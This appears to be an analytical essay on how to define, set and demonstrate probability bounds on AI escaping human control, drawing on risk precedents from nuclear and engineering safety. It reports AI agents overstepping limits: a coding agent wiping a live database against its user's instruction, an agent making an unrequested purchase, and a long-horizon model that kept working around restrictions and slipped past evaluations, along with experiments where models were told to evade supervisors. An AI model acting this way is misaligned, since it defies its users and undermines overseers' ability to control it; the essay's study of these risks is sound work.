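Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants AI companies to calculate the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which he wrote with three of his students, calls this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a leading physicist in the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. Before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945, some of Compton's colleagues had asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere.

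Compton's well-known figure in this debate has changed in the retelling. Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, say he put the risk below three in 100,000. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) gives slightly less than one in three million. Both trace back to a magazine feature that the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 after talking to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her text, in which Compton would have stopped the project if the chance was more than about three in one million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives the same threshold. The figure from Engels and colleagues is therefore ten times Buck's, and the Guardian's is about a ninth of hers.

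If Buck's account is right, Compton had an unusually complete risk bound. The event was the vaporisation of the Earth, the system was a bomb of known design, the danger would be over almost at once, and he had a limit in mind before he saw the result. The weak point was the source of the probability estimate. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, said in reply to a later article that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but impossible. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan 2023) reports Bethe's claim that Compton had never seen the calculations that settled the question.

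Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons whom Horgan also quotes, suspects that Bethe was playing down how much effort and worry had gone into it. A 1946 paper found that the burning air would always lose more energy than it could use to keep going, though at the most dangerous temperature it would lose only about 1.6 times as much. That temperature was tens of billions of degrees, far above what any bomb under consideration could reach, but Edward Teller still had the calculation redone in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test. The laws of physics had already settled whether the atmosphere could burn, so Compton's estimate of three in a million reflected what he knew, and it would have fallen if he had read Bethe's work.

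Tegmark's estimate for AI is much higher. He told The Guardian that calculations like Compton's gave him a 90% probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The article doesn't include the calculations. In the MIT experiments, Engels and colleagues tested weaker language models as supervisors of stronger ones in four simple settings. They looked at a gap of 400 Elo points, which in chess would give the weaker player an expected score of about 9%. At that gap, they estimate that supervision would succeed between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time, depending on the setting, so it would fail between 48% and 91% of the time. In the most successful setting, a supervisor could succeed 50% of the time by guessing.

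These figures are not yet estimates of the Compton constant, and Engels and colleagues say that more realistic tests would have to come first. The experimenters told the stronger models to evade their supervisors, so the results concern how often a system that tries to escape would succeed. The overall probability is that rate multiplied by the chance that a system tries. If a system had a 10% chance of trying and a 90% chance of succeeding if it tried, the risk would be 9%.

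The proposals leave different parts of the bound open.

| Proposal | Event excluded | Systems and actors | Period | Conditions of use | Whose probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's bar, adopted by Soares | More than a billion deaths | One AGI | Not stated | Carrying out a pivotal task | That of people with good reason for it |
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | Anything the verifier rejects | Every near-best policy for one reward | The length of the sequence, which they leave open | Not stated at first, later a simulator | Nobody's, since it is a frequency |
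| Compton, according to Buck | The Earth vaporised | One bomb | The explosion | A planned test | Compton's |
| Engels and colleagues | Escape from human control | AI systems supervised by weaker ones | One attempt, with a formula for more | Not stated | Not stated, though Tegmark wants companies to calculate it |

### Which event the bound excludes

People use the phrase "escape from human control" for very different events. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that could count as loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the damage in dollars. They used these 12 to distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A Deviation does some harm but is easy to contain and causes less than about $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. Bounded loss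 of control does great damage that people can eventually contain, perhaps at great expense. Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, for example through extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded and four were Strict.

The same system could meet a 1% bound on one degree of loss of control and badly fail it on another. Deviations have already happened. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped a company's live database after its user had told it not to change anything, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Read literally, this definition covers both cases, so the probability of loss of control is already 100%, though Stix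 and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant it that way. The International AI Safety Report uses a stricter definition, under which systems have to be operating outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control", and neither incident comes close to meeting it.

A bound at the top of the scale can mislead in the other direction. If an AI system released a virus that killed a billion people and the survivors then contained it and recovered, the deaths would count under Yudkowsky's bar, but the event would be classed as Bounded, not Strict, loss of control. A developer could therefore truthfully put the risk of Strict loss of control below 1% even if the risk of a billion deaths were 20%.

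Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain for their method. Anyone who borrows their scale for a risk bound would have to add it back. Stix and colleagues also warn that control can be lost so gradually that nobody can say on which day it happened. A ten-year bound needs a rule for cases where the decisive step comes in year nine and the damage in year fifteen.

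The bound's coverage also depends on which causes of disaster it includes. Stix and colleagues argue that an AI system could cause a loss of control through an ordinary malfunction even if researchers had solved alignment. A bound would cover this case if it applied to disasters whatever their cause, but not if it applied only to those caused by wrong aims. Most people who might die in such a disaster would presumably prefer the broader bound.

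Their advice on prevention provides a list of conditions of use: what a system is for, where it runs, what it can access (such as a bank account or the internet), and what it has permission to do with that access. A government can learn very little about the risk of a model running a power grid from an estimate for the same model drafting emails for a person to approve. If the developer later gives the model more access, the old estimate no longer applies, even though the model hasn't changed.

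### How small risks add up

A 1% risk per year and a 1% risk in total are very different promises. Engels and colleagues give a formula for the case in which people face the same danger again and again. If each exposure carries a probability p of losing control for good, and exposures come at intervals of length τ (tau), then the probability of still being in control after a time t is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ).

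If p is 1% and τ is one year, values chosen for illustration, the probability of still being in control after 50 years is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, so the risk over the whole period is 39.5%. The "control half-life", the time until the probability of having lost control reaches 50%, is about 69 years. If the exposures came every three months instead, perhaps because companies released new systems that often, the half-life would be about 17 years. Keeping the 50-year total to 1% would require a yearly risk of about 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

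Risk accumulates across developers as it does across years. If ten developers each run a one-off risk of 1%, and the risks are independent, the probability that at least one of them causes the catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Every developer could therefore meet a 1% bound while the total risk was nearly ten times that. If all ten ran a 1% risk every year for 50 years, catastrophe would be more than 99% likely. A government therefore needs a bound on the total risk from all developers, which it can then divide among them.

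Some people might prefer to state the bound per action, since AI agents could take an enormous number of them. Holding the total risk to 1% over a trillion actions would limit the risk of each action to about one in a hundred trillion, which is too low for any developer to measure by counting failures.

All of these calculations assume that the risks are independent and constant, which they often won't be. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that an alignment method is perfect and a 50% chance that it leaves a 2% risk every year. The risk for the first year is still 1%, but over 50 years it comes to about 32% rather than 39.5%, because no risk accumulates if the method is perfect. Ten developers who use the same method may likewise all succeed or all fail together, in which case their combined risk is close to 1% rather than 9.6%.

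A rate per action makes some sense for honest mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file, because they are at least partly independent. But a wrong aim is the same in every copy of a system and affects everything the system does. If developers are 99% sure that a superintelligence has no such aim, the risk is 1% whether it takes a thousand actions or a trillion. That 1% depends entirely on whether the developers are right about the system, and running it more often doesn't average out their error.

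### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Suppose a developer's experts study a new system and conclude that the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%. They are 90% sure of their analysis. If it is wrong, they think the risk could be about 30%. The total is then

(0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 30%) = 0.09% + 3%, or about 3.1%.

The true figure for these experts is thus 31 times the one in their report, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that their analysis is wrong. If more work on the system cut the 0.1% to zero, the total would still be 3%. If they instead halved their doubt about the analysis, the total would fall to 1.6%. To get it below 1%, they would have to be about 97% sure that the analysis was sound.

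The numbers are invented, but the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg describe the same structure in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). A risk assessment, they argue, gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its main argument is correct. Their example was particle colliders, which critics feared might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva and concludes that when the stated risk is very low, most of the real risk comes from the chance that the assessment is wrong. Such errors are not rare, and the paper cites research that found flawed statistical results in one in ten articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

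Ord and his co-authors consider the objection that their argument would forbid everything, since nobody can strictly disprove that dropping a pencil will end the world. The argument does need some limit to avoid that result. For a pencil, however, the danger would be negligible even if a particular proof of its safety were flawed, so the second number in the sum is almost zero and doubt about the proof hardly matters. Many serious researchers already think the danger from superintelligence is large, so an assessor has good reason to set the second number at something like 30% in that case.

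They also say that even someone who gave their argument only a 10% chance of being right should treat official estimates quite differently. In the example above, putting 90% weight on the experts' 0.1% and 10% on the corrected 3.1% gives a risk of about 0.4%, four times the official estimate.

A risk bound should therefore specify whether its number includes the chance that the analysis is wrong. Otherwise, a developer can meet a very strict bound with an argument that has a one-in-ten chance of being mistaken.

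### Whether the numbers are only opinions

One objection to this arithmetic is that nobody knows what numbers to put into it. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will kill everyone. A researcher's p(doom), or probability of an AI catastrophe, is a best guess, and these guesses vary widely. Engels and colleagues report that Yann LeCun considers the risk of losing control negligible, that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, puts it at about 10–20%, and that Geoffrey Hinton thinks loss of control is the default outcome. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* reports that "superforecasters", people who forecast world events professionally, are more optimistic than AI experts.

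Some of this disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for the death of all humans within a decade, whereas Tegmark's 90% is for an "existential threat" with no date. Stating the event and the period would make the estimates comparable, but MIRI's and LeCun's would still be far apart.

The best reply is in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned NASA about the launch in 1986, and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on, just as people estimating AI risk have none. Probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and disputed, and they have to come from expert judgement. But people have nothing better to work with when they can't avoid a choice and doing nothing is just one of the options.

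A company that decides to build a superintelligence is implicitly assuming an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose it thinks catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as success would be good, and that not building would leave things as they are. Then building makes sense only if the probability of catastrophe is below 1%. A director who votes to build is acting as if the probability were below 1%, even if they say it is unknowable.

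This reply has limits, because the implied probability depends on what the company expects to happen if it doesn't build. If it believes that a reckless rival will build a superintelligence anyway and kill everyone, it might rationally accept a 50% risk of its own. Yudkowsky reasons this way, which is why his bar would be absurd in a world where governments could prevent anyone from building. The reply shows that a decision-maker can't avoid having a probability, but it doesn't make that probability more accurate or show that other people should trust it.

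So the objection matters most when deciding whose probability counts. Tegmark told The Guardian that companies have to calculate the percentage instead of saying "we feel good about it", and he hopes that a consensus among several companies would create the political will for global safety rules. A calculation would at least let outsiders see the assumptions, but the companies would be assessing themselves, and Leike had already warned that people easily believe what suits them.

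An independent panel would still need a rule for combining its members' views. Suppose nine of its ten members put the risk at practically zero and the tenth puts it at 90%. The average is 9%, which fails a 1% bound, but the median is practically zero, which passes. Experts disagree so widely that a government would have to choose the panel and the rule before seeing the estimates. Otherwise, it could pick whichever rule gave the answer it wanted.

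## Choosing how much risk to accept

The 1% in these examples is only a round number. A government could set an actual limit by copying those that engineers already work to, or by weighing the danger against what people alive today stand to gain. Engineering precedent suggests a limit of one in a million a year at most, and perhaps far less, while one calculation of the benefits would justify a one-off risk of 97%. A government could also treat the limit as a political choice, in which case it has to decide who should make that choice and how much should depend on it.

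### Limits borrowed from engineering

Structural engineers accept some risk that a building will fall down, but they keep the estimated probability below a target that depends on how bad the failure would be. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) lists targets from several fields as log-odds, the base-10 logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of failure. A log-odds of −3.90, for example, is a probability of about one in 7,900. The table converts some of the other targets to probabilities.

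| What might fail | How | Highest target probability |
|---|---|---|
| US storage shed | Gradually, without the damage spreading | 1 in 7,900 a year |
| US home or business | Gradually, without the damage spreading | 1 in 33,000 a year |
| US home or business | Suddenly, with the damage spreading widely | 1 in 1.4 million a year |
| US hospital | Suddenly, with the damage spreading widely | 1 in 10 million a year |
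| US bridge | Structural failure | 1 in 320,000 a year, or 1 in 4,300 over 75 years |
| European concert hall | Structural failure | 1 in 10 million a year |
| US nuclear reactor | Damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| US nuclear reactor | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| US airliner | Catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |

Zamalloa-Chion had a language model's help with the research, so anyone drafting a law should consult the standards themselves. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) does give the same figure for aviation. The units also matter, because an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year at a risk of one in a billion per hour has a risk of about one in 330,000 per year.

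These numbers are far smaller than the ones people discuss for AI. Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper, turned out to have about a one in 16 (6%) chance of collapsing each year, which was unacceptable. Dalrymple's figure for human extinction, 5–8%, is about the same. Zamalloa-Chion thinks many people are far too comfortable with probabilities of extinction that no regulator would tolerate for a single death.

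The most direct way to apply the precedent is to consider the risk to one person. According to Koessler and colleagues, many regulators limit the risk that an activity kills any given individual to one in a million a year. Extinction would kill that individual too, so the same limit would hold the yearly risk of extinction to one in a million.

But regulators usually set a separate, stricter limit for accidents that kill many people at once. The simplest kind keeps the expected number of deaths constant, so an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times less likely. On the charts that the US Bureau of Reclamation uses for its dams, this limit is a line with a slope of −1. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit falls with the square of the number of deaths. For an accident that kills 10 × N people, it is 10⁻⁵/N² a year, or one in 100,000 for ten deaths, one in ten million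 for 100 deaths and one in a billion for 1,000.

This extra strictness makes sense if people learn from accidents. After the first of ten small disasters, engineers can change the design and perhaps prevent the other nine. If the same harm comes from one disaster ten times as large, they can change the design only after all of it has happened, and after extinction nobody would be left to change it.

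Nobody wrote these rules with human extinction in mind, but they can be extrapolated to it. If we start from the Dutch limit for ten deaths and hold the expected number of deaths constant, the permitted probability of an event that kills eight billion people would be about 10⁻¹⁴ a year. Under the Dutch formula itself, it would be about 10⁻²³ a year.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Adrian Kent considered how much risk of catastrophe from particle colliders is acceptable. By comparison with the rules on radiation, he arrived at a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even though his assumptions were very tolerant of risk and put no value on future generations. One safety study had put the risk of a catastrophe below two in 100 million, which Kent points out is equivalent to as many as 120 expected deaths.

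The precedents differ by up to 17 orders of magnitude when extrapolated this far, and they differ considerably even within their normal range. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. This 100,000-fold difference probably arose because each regulator chose a number that its own industry could meet, not because the Swiss value lives that much more than the British do.

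### A limit taken from nature

In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, András Kornai (2014) tries to derive a limit on AI risk from the dangers people already face. Designers of radioactive equipment keep its emissions far below natural background radiation, so that the added danger is negligible. Kornai applies the same approach to extinction. There have been five great extinctions in the past half billion years, or one every 100 million years. If the next one killed a billion people, that would average ten deaths a year, compared with about 500 from hornets, wasps and bees. An AGI should be less dangerous than this background extinction risk by a safety factor of 10^s. With s = 2, it would have to be 100 times less dangerous.

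He then turns this into a failure rate for each logic operation, the smallest step of a computation. He assumes a processor can carry out at most 10⁵⁶ operations a year, or 10⁶⁴ in the 10⁸ years between natural extinctions. An AGI may therefore push the wrong button at most once in 10^(64+s) operations.

The exponent is less reliable than it looks. Kornai says he bases the processor's speed on the Planck time, the shortest interval in which a processor could do anything. But one operation per Planck time, about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, gives only about 6 × 10⁵⁰ operations a year, and the limit would then be one failure in roughly 10⁵⁹ operations. At the 10¹⁷ operations a year he gives for a real computer, it would be one in 10²⁵. The figure worth keeping is the yearly risk, which is one in 100 million before the safety factor at any of these speeds.

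A rate per operation also has the same weakness as a rate per action, since a wrong aim doesn't cause failures at random. A reader of an online summary of *Bounding the impact of AGI* made much the same objection using computer chips. The reader argued that a chip works because transistor failures are concentrated in rare events that destroy all the transistors at once, such as a tree falling on the house. Those events are still far too likely for any one transistor to be almost certain never to fail.

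Kornai concludes that only mathematics can offer a strong enough guarantee, since even the best physical measurements are accurate to only about 12 digits. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that any rational agent must respect the freedom and well-being of others, and Kornai hopes to turn this argument into a formal proof that would bind an AGI as firmly as arithmetic does. But proofs can contain mistakes, and Kornai estimates from three well-known errors that at least one mathematics or physics paper in a million is wrong. A one-in-a-million chance of a mistake is already 100 times his yearly limit. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, another work on collider safety, calls an error probability of that size "alarmingly high" when a global catastrophe is at stake.

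Kornai proposes relying only on short proofs that many people can check. He imagines a bet on the classification of finite simple groups, a mathematical result whose original proof fills about 20,000 pages. Anyone who presses a button gets $100 if the proof is sound and dies if it isn't. The experts all believe the proof, but he doesn't expect many of them to press the button.

One could also question using natural risk as the standard. People already live with human-made dangers, such as nuclear war, that are probably much greater than the risk of an asteroid. If a superintelligence could remove some of those dangers, a limit based on asteroids alone might rule out a machine that would make people safer overall.

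The same objection applies to the engineering limits. A regulator can insist on a safer bridge because the builder can usually make it safer with a bit more steel, and few people die while they wait for it. Zamalloa-Chion defends similar caution about AI by saying that we face no looming existential threat for which superintelligence is the only hope. This defense depends largely on whether that accurately describes our situation without superintelligence.

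### What people alive today would gain

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of the disease. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because about 170,000 people already die every day, and without some great advance in medicine everyone now alive will die too.

His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Suppose that a successful superintelligence cured ageing, so that everybody had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. They could then expect to live for another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills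 everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x has to be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence, and m₁ is the risk after a successful launch. The weights q₀ and q₁ stand for the quality of life before and after, and they cancel out if life is equally good in both cases. When the yearly risk is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk, so in the example m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. If a superintelligence failed to cure ageing and raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, x would have to be below 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

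The 97% figure is arithmetically correct, but the benefit is a strange one. At that level of risk, expected remaining life is 3% of 1,400 years, or 42 years. That is two years more than the average person would otherwise have, but it comes with a 97% chance that everyone dies immediately.

The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing, as the drop from 97% to 33% shows. It also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. In his later models, Bostrom often discounts the future by 3% a year. Discounting reduces the value of future years in the same way as a constant risk of death, so applying this discount to the simple model means adding 0.03 to both m₀ and m₁. The limit then falls from 97% to 44%. The table shows how the limit from his formula changes with this discount and with a better quality of life.

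| Life expectancy after success | Same quality | Twice the quality | Same quality, 3% discount | Twice the quality, 3% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% | 44% | 72% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% | 15% | 58% |

Aversion to risk makes surprisingly little difference. Bostrom grants that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them, and he models this by counting each extra year for a little less than the one before. With a level of aversion taken from health economics, and no discount, the acceptable chance of death falls only from 97% to about 93%. Most people would surely refuse a 93% chance of death for almost any prize. They may be mistaken, but it is at least as likely that the model doesn't describe what they care about.

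Even the lowest figure in the table is 150,000 times as high as a limit of one in a million. But a government can't use any of these figures to decide how much risk to accept, because the model leaves out the possibility of waiting. A dying patient might rightly prefer an operation with a 90% risk of death to no operation, and still put it off for a month if a better surgeon were on the way. The 97% figure is the risk above which never launching is better than launching now. Bostrom knows this, and spends most of his paper on how long to wait.

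The model also includes only one kind of failure, in which everyone dies immediately. If a launch could leave people alive but permanently powerless under a hostile system, that outcome would need its own probability and quality weight. Some of those lives might be worse than no life at all, which would lower the limit further.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

The model's most important assumption is that only the interests of people who exist now count, which Bostrom calls the person-affecting perspective. He leaves the impersonal perspective, which also includes everyone who might live in the future, for later work. He had argued in 2003 that, from that perspective, even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction.

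The reason is the length of the future. Galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose that people and their descendants could flourish for one billion years. A delay of ten million years would use up 1% of that time, while cutting the probability of extinction by one percentage point would save 1% of it on average. A one-point cut would be worth any delay shorter than ten million years, even though a delay close to that limit would outlast everyone now alive and several hundred thousand generations after them.

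On this view, even a 1% risk is far too high if waiting would reduce it. A century of research that lowered the risk from 1% to 0.9% would save a million years on average, in exchange for a delay of 100 years. The argument supports delay for as long as delay keeps making the launch safer. It doesn't imply that people should never build a superintelligence, since a future without one might be much shorter or poorer.

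However, it is less robust than the huge numbers make it seem. If other dangers carried a constant 0.1% risk of extinction every year, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 years. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of about ten years instead of ten million. This holds even if a superintelligence would remove those dangers, because people would still face the 0.1% risk in every year of waiting. Bostrom cites a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which faster economic growth can similarly improve humanity's long-run chances by shortening a dangerous period.

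So the same philosopher has provided a case for accepting enormous risks and a case for waiting almost indefinitely to remove small ones. The two are consistent because they are based on different people's interests, and testing can't show whose interests a government should consider. Most people presumably care a great deal about their own lives and somewhat about distant descendants, so they would want a level of risk in between, but that range is too wide to narrow the choice much.

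### Who takes the risk and who gains

The comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's consent, which every hospital requires. A launch is more like an operation on everybody, including the people who refused. Koessler and colleagues mention consent as one possible test of whether a risk is acceptable, but nobody could obtain it from eight billion people, and some of them would have good reason to say no.

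People could disagree about how much risk to accept because of their age alone. Suppose that success would add 20 years to everyone's life. An 85-year-old with five years left would live longer on average if the risk of death were below 1 − 5/25, or 80%. For a child with 70 years left, the risk would have to be below 1 − 70/90, or 22%. If success would instead give both of them 1,400 years, their limits would be 99.6% and 95%, so they would disagree much less.

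Bostrom makes the same point about people who are ill, poor or miserable, who have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. The ill and the old are also less able to wait for better odds. Many public policies give extra weight to the people who are worst off, and he thinks doing so here would favour an earlier launch. He argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, despite being younger, because their lives are shorter, so their youth doesn't give them more reason to wait.

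On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, there is little value in living much beyond 70, so an old person who has had a full life has less of a claim than a child. This view would favour waiting to build superintelligence, because the young have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects it because he thinks people tire of life in old age mainly through illness and loneliness, both of which a superintelligence might cure.

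He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds were willing to give up at most a month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. This is good evidence that the very old still want to live, but people who won't give up two months for excellent health may also be unwilling to risk all the time they have left for a better life after a launch.

People might also refuse something that is in their own interest. A grandmother might prefer to wait for the sake of her grandchildren, even if an early launch were her own best chance. Bostrom expects such cases roughly to cancel out, because young people also love their parents and grandparents. He may be right about the total, but the old and the ill still might not vote the way his model suggests.

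Safety regulators tend to set stricter limits for people who are vulnerable or did not choose the risk. Koessler and colleagues report that US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits around schools, hospitals and prisons. The people there are often less able to get away, and they didn't choose to live beside a gas plant. According to Zamalloa-Chion, American rules for rocket launches permit a risk of one in 100,000 per launch for the most endangered worker but only one in a million for a member of the public. The worker took the job and gets paid for it. By the same reasoning, the staff of an AI company could accept a higher risk than everyone else, but a superintelligence that escaped control would also endanger people outside the company.

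The gains are also uneven. A successful launch might help everybody, but the company would make an extraordinary profit, and its home country would probably benefit more than others. If the launch failed, the rest of the world would suffer as much as the shareholders. The company therefore has a reason to accept more risk than the public would, even if its directors are honest and value their own lives. This is a strong argument against letting companies set the acceptable level of risk.

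### Making it a public decision

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI think that regulators should choose how much risk to accept. They use the term "risk threshold" for a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. A risk bound for loss of control would be one example. When they wrote, in June 2024, AI companies did not appear to have clear limits of this kind. Sixteen companies had recently promised at a summit in Seoul to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but the promise allowed them to define these thresholds by a model's capabilities instead of by the probability of harm.

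A risk threshold is useful mainly because somebody sets it in advance. Once a company has built a system and estimated its danger, it has a strong incentive to decide that the estimate is acceptable. For much the same reason, Kent wanted scientists to agree on risk limits for collider experiments beforehand, and to include experts with no stake in the experiments. A threshold also makes different dangers comparable. Without one, a company could easily fail to notice that it tolerates far more expected deaths from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Finally, a threshold lets developers find the cheapest way to meet it, which matters because today's safety methods may soon be out of date.

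A threshold is only as good as the estimates people compare with it. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst events have no precedent. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which have the intelligence on terrorists. A firm threshold gives a company a new incentive to produce a low estimate, and with so much uncertainty it can probably find a plausible way to do so. If regulators demand a lower number, companies could simply make worse arguments to meet it. Zamalloa-Chion wants very strict standards but dreads "clever arguments from AI labs" that the probability of doom is one in ten billion.

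Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger extra safety measures. Suppose a regulator limits how much a new model may add to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Analysts first trace the steps to such an attack, from a terrorist group getting the idea to making and releasing the weapon. They then estimate how much biological skill the model would need to push the risk over that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. The company can test for it directly, which is much easier than estimating the probability of an attack every time it trains a model.

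Even then, Koessler and colleagues want the risk threshold to inform the decision, not determine it. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to run more tests or tell its board or a regulator, who could have the power to stop the release. The threshold could carry more weight as estimates become more reliable. Limiting its role is sensible given how poor the estimates are, but it gives up part of what made thresholds attractive. They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that seems too lax if the model has large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimate, but a company that wants to release its model will usually believe at least one of these.

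A regulator would also have to decide what to compare the risk with. For a danger that already exists, such as cyberattacks, the regulator can reasonably count only the risk that the new system adds. But if a company may assume that its rivals will soon release something just as dangerous, its own system adds very little risk, and every company can use the same excuse. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might behave recklessly because it expects the others to. For loss of control, which has no background level, the regulator could avoid this problem by limiting the total risk from all developers.

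None of this produces a number, and Koessler and colleagues don't offer one for AI. They say that most regulators have copied their limits from other industries, which may not work here because AI could bring benefits that no other industry does. The alternative is to weigh costs and benefits from scratch. The shipping industry did something like this. It took the ratio of economic benefit to deaths in aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and applied it to ships. But it measured benefit by company revenue, and a cure for ageing from AI might be worth far more than anyone could charge for it.

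Many regulators set two limits on risk instead of one. Above the higher limit, the activity may not go ahead whatever its benefits. Below the lower limit, the operator doesn't have to do anything more. Between them, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the safety gained. British nuclear regulators, for instance, treat a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Two limits might suit superintelligence better than one, because a developer just under the maximum would still have to make its system safer if the burden of doing so, much of which would be delay, were reasonable.

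Capability thresholds are less suited to loss of control than to biological weapons. They are useful for identifying when a system has become dangerous enough to need safeguards, but a superintelligence would presumably have passed all of them. The decision to launch it depends on whether the safeguards and alignment methods work, so somebody would still have to estimate the probability that they fail and compare it with the accepted level of risk.

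## Showing that the bound is met

Developers usually start by testing a system on many tasks and watching for behaviour that would be catastrophic in the real world. If they see none, they can still put a limit on the failure rate. A system that fails each test with probability p will pass n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A system with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such series, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound.

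By this rule, showing a failure rate below 1% takes 300 tests without a failure, and showing a rate below one in a million takes three million. If one test fails, the three million rises to about 4.7 million. If each test were a simulated week of work, three million tests would take more than 57,000 years of running time, although a company could divide them among many copies of the system. Even with a failure rate just below one in a million, a system that did a million tasks a day could cause nearly one catastrophe a day.

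Current tests are much smaller. Anthropic calls the automated behavioural audit, which Leike cited, its most comprehensive alignment test. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, the audit had roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026). If some kind of bad behaviour never appeared in 2,000 independent tests, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.15%, or about one in 670. That many tests can find common faults, but showing a rate below one in a million would take 1,500 times as many.

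The rule also assumes that the tests are representative of the situations the system will encounter in use, and that they are independent, so each one is a separate chance to catch a fault. Neither assumption is reliable for advanced AI.

### Tests that missed the failures

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what went wrong that year when OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model trained to work on a single problem for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction. The new model often kept looking for a way around it, and sometimes found one. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught this behaviour. Checking each action separately didn't work well either, because every step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

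OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and it added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. It then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. By 20 July, several weeks after restoring limited access, it had seen no successful serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

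This is a sensible way to repair a product, and OpenAI found that doing better on the new tests also led to safer behaviour in real use. But replaying known failures mostly shows that the safeguards can handle the failures they were built to fix. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers should also learn from limited, closely watched use. That works as long as people can recover from the mistakes, and they could not recover from a takeover by a superintelligence.

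### When one pass predicts the next

Independence matters even more. Say developers think there is a 20% chance that a new system is dangerous. A safe system always passes their test, while a dangerous one passes 80% of the time. After k independent passes, the probability that the system is dangerous is

(0.2 × 0.8ᵏ) / (0.2 × 0.8ᵏ + 0.8).

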